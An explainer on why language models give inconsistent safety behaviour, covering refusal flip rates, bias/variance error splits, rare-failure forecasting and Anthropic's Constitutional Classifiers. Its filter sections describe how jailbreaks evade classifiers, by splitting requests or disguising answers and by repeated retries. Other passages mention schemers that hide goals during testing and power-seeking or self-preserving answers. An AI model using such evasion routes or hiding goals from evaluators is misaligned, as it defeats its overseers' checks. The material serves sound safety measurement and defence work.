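# Making a language model's behaviour consistent: filters, majority votes, fine-tuning and cleaner training data

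## What does it mean for a model to be aligned on average but inconsistent?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A page-long answer takes several hundred such picks. People call a model aligned when it answers as its developer intends, which means correctly, usefully and without helping anyone who is planning serious harm. Researchers mostly test for this by running the model on many prompts and reporting an average. That average may be very good even though a few prompts, or a few runs of one prompt, produce a harmful or wrong answer.

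### How a prompt becomes an answer

The program picks each token partly by chance. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the second will turn up in about one run in ten, and the rest of the answer will then build on it. Picking tokens this way is called *sampling*, and each answer it produces is a *sample*. The *temperature* setting controls how random the pick is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so odds of nine to one at temperature 1 become 81 to one at temperature 0.5 and three to one at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same prompt with the same seed and settings should give the same answer every time.

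A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differ because the server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers, which can change the last digits of the sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, those digits can determine which one the model picks. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate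 speed test the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. These routines make a model's answers repeatable but don't improve their quality.

The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, including the abuse and bad advice in it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or preferences. Most alignment work today is fine-tuning meant to correct or suppress behaviour learned in pretraining, according to IBM's *What is LLM alignment?*, a vendor's explainer.

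In *Position*, an essay in favour of training models for self-consistency, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write out what fine-tuning maximises. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the sum, over training prompts, of the log-probability that the model gives to each example answer. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum, over prompts, of the reward that an outside scorer gives to the model's own answers. A few prompts with bad answers can have little effect on either sum, and neither sum has a term that compares answers to related prompts.

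### What an average hides

A prompt's *per-prompt failure rate* is the share of answers that are harmful or wrong when the model is run on that prompt many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability, meaning the probability that the model's answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, estimates a rate of this sort by running each harmful request 20 times, with different seeds and temperatures, and calculating the share of answers that comply. A benchmark score is the mean of the per-prompt rates, and testers usually estimate it from a single run of each prompt.

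Take two imaginary models and 10,000 prompts. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails every time on 100 of the prompts and never on the other 9,900. Both have an average failure rate of 1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Failures in one pass over all prompts | about 100 | exactly 100 |
| Prompts with at least one failure after 10 passes | about 956 | 100 |
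| Prompts with at least one failure after 100 passes | about 6,340 | 100 |
| Chance that a prompt which just failed fails again | 1% | 100% |
| Failure rate on the worst prompt | 1% | 100% |

A tester who draws 100 of these prompts and runs each once can't tell the models apart. Each model has a little more than a one in three chance of passing all 100. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about scoring AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They point out that accuracy alone does not separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Running every failed prompt a second time would distinguish the two.

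A user who gets a bad answer from A can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, but asking again doesn't help a user who has hit one of B's bad prompts. Someone who wants a harmful answer from A can repeat any prompt until it works, which takes 100 tries on average. With B, they have to find one of the 100 bad prompts, which then works every time. B's developer can list the prompts that fail and study them, but A's developer can't make such a list because any prompt can fail.

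A's failures are *random failures*: they occur on some runs of a prompt and not on others. B's are *systematic failures*, which recur on nearly every run. Statisticians know the pair as variance and bias, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply those terms to one fixed model over repeated runs. (The textbook version retrains the model many times and compares the results.) They split error as

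ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

and then take the variance as a share of the total. For an outcome that is simply pass or fail, scored by squared error, the sum is short. A prompt with failure rate *p* has error *p*, squared bias *p*² and variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the random share of its error is 1 − *p*. On model A that share is 99%, on model B zero. A prompt that fails nine times in ten comes out at 10% random and 90% systematic, which seems right, since nobody who ran it a few times would call the failure a fluke.

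Real models lie between A and B. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found many prompts with failure rates above zero but below 1%, including prompts that the model refused on most runs. Larsen ran harmful requests 20 times each on four small open models. Most requests got the same kind of response every time, but for about a quarter the response changed at least once. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question on science, general knowledge and multiple-choice safety questions, and also had models repair software. On all these tasks the errors were partly systematic and partly random, and the random share rose the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. As models got larger, the random share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. All these results come from 2025 models, and mostly from tasks with one right answer. On open-ended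 safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not their bias, because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, whether that answer is good or bad. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts by refusing a harmful request in nine runs out of ten and starts to comply in the other. At temperature 0 it always refuses. But if it starts to comply in nine runs out of ten at temperature 1, it complies every time at temperature 0, and a failure that was partly random becomes consistent.

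Even small failure rates matter at scale. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. The chance of at least one failure over many prompts is one minus the product of the chances that each goes well. If every prompt failed once in a million runs, running 1,000 test prompts once each would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but a service that handled a million requests would have a 63% chance of at least one. Failure rates usually vary between prompts, though. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk comes from the prompts with the highest rates, so they forecast the risk from the worst prompt a deployment will receive rather than relying on the average.

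### Three things that go by the name of inconsistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey of work since 2019, finds many narrow definitions of consistency that cover different aspects of behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. Repairing a model requires distinguishing three meanings.

One kind of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same prompt. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" only for how a system behaves across repeated runs under identical conditions. This inconsistency shows up as per-prompt failure rates well away from both 0 and 100%.

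Another kind of inconsistency is giving different answers to prompts that should get the same answer, such as a rewording, a translation, or the same question at the end of a long conversation. Rabanser and colleagues call stability under such changes robustness, and give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, is another example. Pres and colleagues observe that each sycophantic answer may look fine by itself, and that the fault appears only when somebody compares the answers given to users with different opinions. They express the consistency requirement as a function that scores a pair of prompts together with their answers, giving 0 if the answers are related in the right way and −1 if they aren't. The right relation isn't always sameness, since a model that calls a statement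 true should call its contradiction false.

Two wordings of the same request are separate prompts, each with its own failure rate, and both rates can be steady. If a model refuses the plain wording on every run but grants a disguised version on every run, its failure on the disguised version is systematic rather than random.

The remaining meaning of "inconsistent" is that a model gives the same wrong answer every time to an unusual prompt. The answer doesn't vary from run to run, but it is inconsistent with the model's good behaviour everywhere else. Qureshi describes a case of this in a write-up of a podcast episode with the alignment researcher Owain Evans. Evans tried several common repairs on models that had picked up bad behaviour in training. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the old behaviour often came back on prompts of a particular kind.

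A consistency score can miss this sort of failure altogether. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent outcomes are on a task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. Model A gets 0.96 on every prompt. Model B gets a perfect 1, as would a model that failed every prompt every time.

### Is consistency always wanted?

*VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models hold steady beliefs on questions of value, treats consistent beliefs as a minimum requirement for value alignment, on the grounds that an agent that endorses contradictory beliefs has no working system of values to align. It makes an exception only for beliefs that apply to different contexts. For example, a person can hold that democracy is better than monarchy in one context and worse in another.

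In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, including Itamar Pres and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argue that exceptions go much further. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that for each there are cases where inconsistency is both justified and desirable. They would keep consistency as a norm that good reasons can override. A model may depart from it when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons visible. They think benchmarks that count every moral inconsistency against a model are misguided and possibly counterproductive.

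One such case might be a question about the lethal dose of a medicine, which a model answers for a hospital pharmacist but declines to answer for someone who has just described an evening of suicidal thoughts. A test based only on the question would penalise the model for this difference.

The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on visible reasons. A model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, and Pres and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to reflect what produced the answer. Pres co-wrote both papers, and they are less opposed than their titles suggest. The essay for self-consistency does not call for perfect consistency either. It warns that models may avoid contradiction by becoming overly cautious, and it leaves open the question of when consistency becomes harmfully rigid.

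Even on the permissive view, much needs fixing. If a model refuses a dangerous request on one run and grants it on the next, no moral or contextual reason can justify the difference, because the two runs differ only in random numbers and some rounding. The same is true when an irrelevant change of wording changes the answer. A harmful answer that the model gives every time is also a fault, even if it raises a consistency score. Variety in stories or lists of ideas is not a fault, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise accept that an agent doing open-ended creative work may take a different route each time. Genuine dilemmas are harder to judge, because two runs may give different answers that are both defensible, even though chance determined which answer each run gave.

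Developers have four main remedies for the harmful and wrong answers. An *external filter* is a separate classifier that reads prompts or answers and blocks, replaces or reroutes those it flags. A *majority vote* draws several samples for one prompt and returns the most common answer, which would fix model A but leave model B unchanged. *Fine-tuning on the failures* trains the finished model further on the prompts where it goes wrong. In *data sanitisation*, the developer removes or rewrites harmful or faulty training examples, then trains or retrains the model on the cleaned data.

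## How often do models contradict themselves, and how is it measured?

Choosing among these remedies requires knowing how much of a model's failure is random and how much is systematic. Testers can only learn this by running the same prompts many times. Larsen did this with harmful requests to small models, and Hägele and colleagues with reasoning models on harder tasks.

### Refusals that change from run to run

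For the study's October 2026 version, Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 876 harmful prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of requests that a model should refuse. They were plain requests, without the tricks people use to get round refusals. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), giving 20 answers per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. Another language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance (some information, with warnings) or compliance.

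Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* (SSI) for a prompt is

SSI = (answers with the most common label) ÷ (all answers)

One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its SSI is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8. The *flip rate* is a cruder measure, the share of prompts on which the label changed at least once.

| Model | Answers that refuse | Mean SSI | Flip rate, all 20 runs | Flip rate, five runs at temperature 0 | Flip rate, five runs at temperature 1 |
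|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9%. Qwen 3 refused most often and also flipped most often, so a model that refuses often does not necessarily refuse consistently.

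Flip rates depend on the number of runs. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping within five runs and a 64% chance within 20. This accounts for part of the gap between the 20-run column and the others, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of runs can't be compared directly.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average flip rate from 7.8% to 19.4% and lowered the mean SSI from 0.977 to 0.942. Lower temperatures did not make these models refuse more. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests this may be because the text was too muddled to help anyone.

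Like the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, the SSI gives a perfect 1 to a prompt that fails every time. It can also hide occasional failures, since a prompt with 16 refusals and four harmful answers scores 0.8 and counts as stable. Reports of the index should therefore include the compliance rate.

Much of the instability came from prompts about copyrighted material, so a good part of the headline flip rate concerns copyright rather than weapons or violence. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, and 45.9% of the answers to them complied. By comparison, 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword afterwards, so the categories are rough, but the pattern makes sense. It is unclear whether reciting a copyrighted passage counts as harm, and training may well have left the models without a settled response.

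Larsen also estimated how many tries a persistent attacker would need. Of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, 454 produced at least one harmful answer, and for the median pair among those 454, Larsen expects the first harmful answer within two tries. An expected wait of two tries implies a compliance rate of 50%, so half of the 454 pairs comply at least that often. Larsen takes the result as a danger even on prompts that a model usually refuses, but many of these pairs are closer to systematic failures than to rare slips.

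### How much of the flipping comes from the judge?

A label can change because the model's answer changed or because the judge labelled similar answers differently. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to label the answers of all four models, and the figures in the table come from those labels. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labelled the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 answers for which both gave valid labels.

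That sounds better than it is, because most of the answers are refusals. Two judges who handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as these two, would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.891 − 0.712) ÷ (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

The agreement between the two judges is only moderate for a study in which a single changed label counts as a flip, though Larsen calls it substantial. Of the 2,915 answers that the Claude judge marked as compliance, the Llama judge marked 1,417 as compliance and 940 as refusals. With the Llama judge, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 32% instead of 27.3%.

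Larsen's checks indicate how much the result depends on labelling. Keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed reduced the flip rate for the two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Merging partial answers with compliance reduced the four-model average from 24.9% to 17.8%, and merging them with refusals reduced it to 11.4%. The Claude judge also gave inconsistent labels to identical text. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature 0 for each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled the answers to nine of those prompts inconsistently.

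These models do change their answers, but the rate could be from a tenth to a quarter of prompts, depending on what counts as a change. Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Random and systematic error in reasoning models

Hägele and colleagues worked with larger models, mostly on questions with known answers, so they could measure systematic error as well as variation. They call the random share of a model's error its *error-incoherence* and calculate it from the variance and error summed over all questions.

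On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose a model picks the right one of four options in 60% of runs. Its error-incoherence, measured by squared error, is 60% if all its other answers are the same wrong option and 73% if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The paper's main figures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between probabilities, but squared error gave the same overall pattern.

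The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs to fix) and a set of questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down.

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples per question came from three runs with each of ten different sets of example questions placed before it. The "variance" on those tests therefore includes both changes between identical runs and changes caused by an irrelevant difference in the prompt.

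Hägele and colleagues found that long reasoning is linked to random errors even among runs of the same question, so the link isn't only due to harder questions usually taking longer. When they split each question's runs at the median length, the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and almost the same accuracy. Splitting the software repairs by number of actions gave the same result.

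Allowing a model more reasoning doesn't necessarily make it erratic. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that developers offer to make a model work longer, accuracy went up and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The erratic behaviour appeared in runs that were unusually long for their question. A developer might use unusual length as a warning sign, though the paper doesn't test this.

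Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions, but on the hardest group the random share of error did not fall. The researchers call the trend on that group noisy, and Llama 3 was an exception in a repeat with other model families. They also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance.

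Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls. If a model's squared bias falls from 10 to 2 and its variance falls from 10 to 8, its total error halves, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues suggest from their results that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticised this inference. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but this is no evidence that it would fail to pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent.

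Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. He rejected another complaint, that the paper's assumptions rule out deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal of their own. He replied that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want, so its failures would show up as bias. That is right in principle, but the test has to include prompts on which the model acts on its hidden goal, because a schemer that behaves well throughout the test adds nothing to the bias or the variance term.

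Other critics object to the measure or to the strength of the evidence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding on reasoning length but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three mechanisms, each with its own causes and fixes. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results can't establish the conclusion because they also fit a hypothesis unrelated to the models tested.

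These objections weaken the prediction about future AI more than the measurement. A developer choosing a repair needs to know only how much of today's error changes from run to run, and error-incoherence measures this fairly well when reported with the total error. Averaging several answers, for example, reduces only the variance, which is the part that changes between runs.

### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

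Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully fix random failures. Answers still vary with the load on the server, as described earlier, and a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

The variation starts with rounding. A computer that keeps three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 and gets 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, he got 102 different totals.

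The size of the batch matters because it decides how the processor's cores divide the work. With many requests in a batch, each core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each list between several cores and then combine the partial sums, which changes the order of addition. He shows that the supposedly unpredictable order in which cores finish, which people often blame, is not the main cause. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time.

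In Larsen's refusal tests at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text on all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Most of the differences in text didn't change whether the model refused. The flip rates were 5.1% for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen, and some of those flips came from the judge.

An older experiment shows how a model can give repeatable answers and still contradict itself. In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models moral scenarios with two possible actions. In one, a teacher catches a student cheating and can either report it or assault the student. The researchers swapped the order of the actions, the letters labelling them, or both, and checked whether the model still chose the same action. They ran the commercial models at temperature 0. For the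 open models, they took the letter with the higher probability, which involves no sampling.

The average consistency score was 84.8% on scenarios with a clear answer and 60.7% on dilemmas, where a coin toss would score 50%. Many models favoured a particular letter or position. On dilemmas, Llama 2 13B tended to choose option B regardless of its content. For GPT-3.5, changing the labels from A and B to C and D cut consistency on the clear scenarios from 78.3% to 43.0%, while removing the labels raised it to 96.9%. These models are long out of date, but a model that always picks B would still pass any consistency test that only repeats the same prompt.

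### How many samples does a test need?

If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate, five runs will miss the failure about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). A tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Per-prompt failure rate | Chance that 5 samples miss it | Chance that 20 samples miss it | Samples needed to see it with 95% probability |
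|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is three divided by the failure rate. Similarly, after *n* runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After twenty clean runs, the failure rate could still be almost 14%. Some of the prompts that never flipped in Larsen's study may therefore fail occasionally.

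Larsen recommends far fewer samples because he asked a different question. For Llama 3.1 8B, he checked how often a small sample gives the same label as the majority of all 20 answers. One answer matched for 92.5% of prompts, three for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. When he fixed the temperature and compared against the majority of five runs instead, a single answer matched for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He advises one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test combines answers from several temperatures.

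Those numbers are enough to learn what a model usually does, but someone looking for harm needs to know what it does occasionally. If a prompt gets 15 refusals and five harmful answers, its majority label is "refusal", so a test that samples one refusal counts as correct even though the model gives a harmful answer a quarter of the time.

Repeating one prompt also can't reveal systematic failures on other prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts fail on every run and the rest never do, as with model B in the earlier example. Running one randomly chosen prompt 299 times has only a 1% chance of finding a failure, while running 299 different prompts once each has a 95% chance. A sensible test covers many prompts first, then repeats those that failed or gave mixed answers, plus a random selection of the others, because a prompt that passed may still fail occasionally.

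All this assumes independent runs at the settings users will get. Running the model 299 times at temperature 0 mostly repeats one answer, so the results are little use for estimating the failure rate at temperature 1.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Seeing a one-in-a-million failure with 95% probability would take about three million runs of the prompt. To avoid much of that work, Jones and colleagues often calculate a prompt's failure rate instead of counting failures. They multiply the model's token probabilities to get the chance that it will produce one particular harmful sentence. They then use the highest failure rates in a small test to forecast the highest rate for any prompt in a much larger deployment.

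The forecast converts each prompt's failure rate *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

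If *p* is the failure rate of the worst prompt, −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an imaginary test where the worst prompt in 100 fails once in a million runs and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000, that factor is two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 should fail about once in 460 runs, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would very probably see no failures.

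Jones and colleagues use such forecasts to estimate three quantities: the failure rate of the worst prompt, the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when every prompt runs once. The second quantity picks out failures that are largely systematic.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the score of the worst prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed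 by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

Those figures are for the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many wordings. So in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

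The method also worked without an attacker. The team used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a two-option question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The team acknowledges that a model may answer such questions differently from how it acts in open-ended work.

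Each forecast relies on only ten prompts, so it is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. The sets used to check the forecasts were at most a thousand times the size of the test, far below the scale of a real deployment. More seriously, the method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and changes tactics breaks that assumption, and so do ordinary users who find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, using the prompts people send.

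## How does an external filter work, and what does it cost?

An external filter is usually another language model, often smaller than the one it guards, trained to estimate the probability that a text is harmful. The system blocks the text if this score is above a set *threshold*. With a threshold of 0.7, it blocks a text that scores 0.8 and passes one that scores 0.6.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. In an extreme case from *BELLS-O*, an independent comparison of 33 filters (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the commercial filter Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of disguised harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in similar disguises.

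What a filter can block depends on what it reads. An input filter reads the prompt before the model answers. If a prompt produces a bad answer on one run in ten, an input filter has to block all ten runs or none, because the prompt is the same each time. An output filter reads the answer, so it can block the bad one and pass the other nine. An exchange filter reads the prompt and answer together, which helps when neither looks harmful alone.

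### Anthropic's 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a chemical weapon, for example, takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable answers about most of them.

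The researchers start with a *constitution*, a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and answers on each topic. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them using known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a topic in many forms. They add harmless conversations and fine-tune one classifier for prompts and another for answers. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new data.

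Adding the training examples generated from the list of allowed topics improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues think these examples helped the classifiers recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds.

After every token, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate whether the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once this score passes the threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but they may see some harmful text before the filter acts. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 had already revealed harmful information when the classifier stopped them.

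The researchers set the two thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the refusal rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The finished system reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. These attempts used techniques that the researchers had left out of the training data. On 5,000 real conversations with Claude, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Compute rose by an estimated 23.7%, based on token counts and prices. The average prompt was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607, so most of the extra work was reading prompts.

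False positives were much more common on difficult chemistry questions. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so the researchers attribute the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

The paper also reports thousands of hours of testing by people, but they tested an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. A service that refused so much traffic would be useless to most customers, so this result is weak evidence about the later version, which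 raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's later post *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that testers found one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers.

In a random sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

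### The 2026 system

Further testing exposed a weakness in reading prompts and answers separately. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed this and then reduced the cost of running the filter.

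They began with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer, in the context of the prompt, as the model writes. In human testing, it halved the rate of high-risk findings, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, because a larger model had to read the answers.

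To save compute, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a *cascade*. The first reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the second, which is better but uses more compute. The first can have a low threshold, since a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. It used about a third as much compute as the second would on the same traffic, and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 100 units of compute, the cascade takes 33 + 10 = 43, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a more efficient model for the second stage, which by itself cut compute threefold.

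Most of the remaining cost was now in the first stage, so the researchers replaced the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*. The probe reuses these numbers, which the guarded model has to compute anyway. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

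P(harmful) = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations from all layers, **w** the weights and *b* a constant. The function σ converts any total, or *logit*, into a number between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 becomes 50%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

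The probe has to judge each token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. The researchers avoid this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the probe's logit and τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A confident false alarm then counts far more than a token the probe scores as harmless, which suits a filter that stops the answer at the first flag.

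They also average the logit over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger the filter. Both changes improved the probe on a set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The decision depends on a weighted average of the two logits:

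*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives a logit of 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), their weighted average is −0.25, or 44%. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the classifier, so adding a second classifier helped less than adding a probe.

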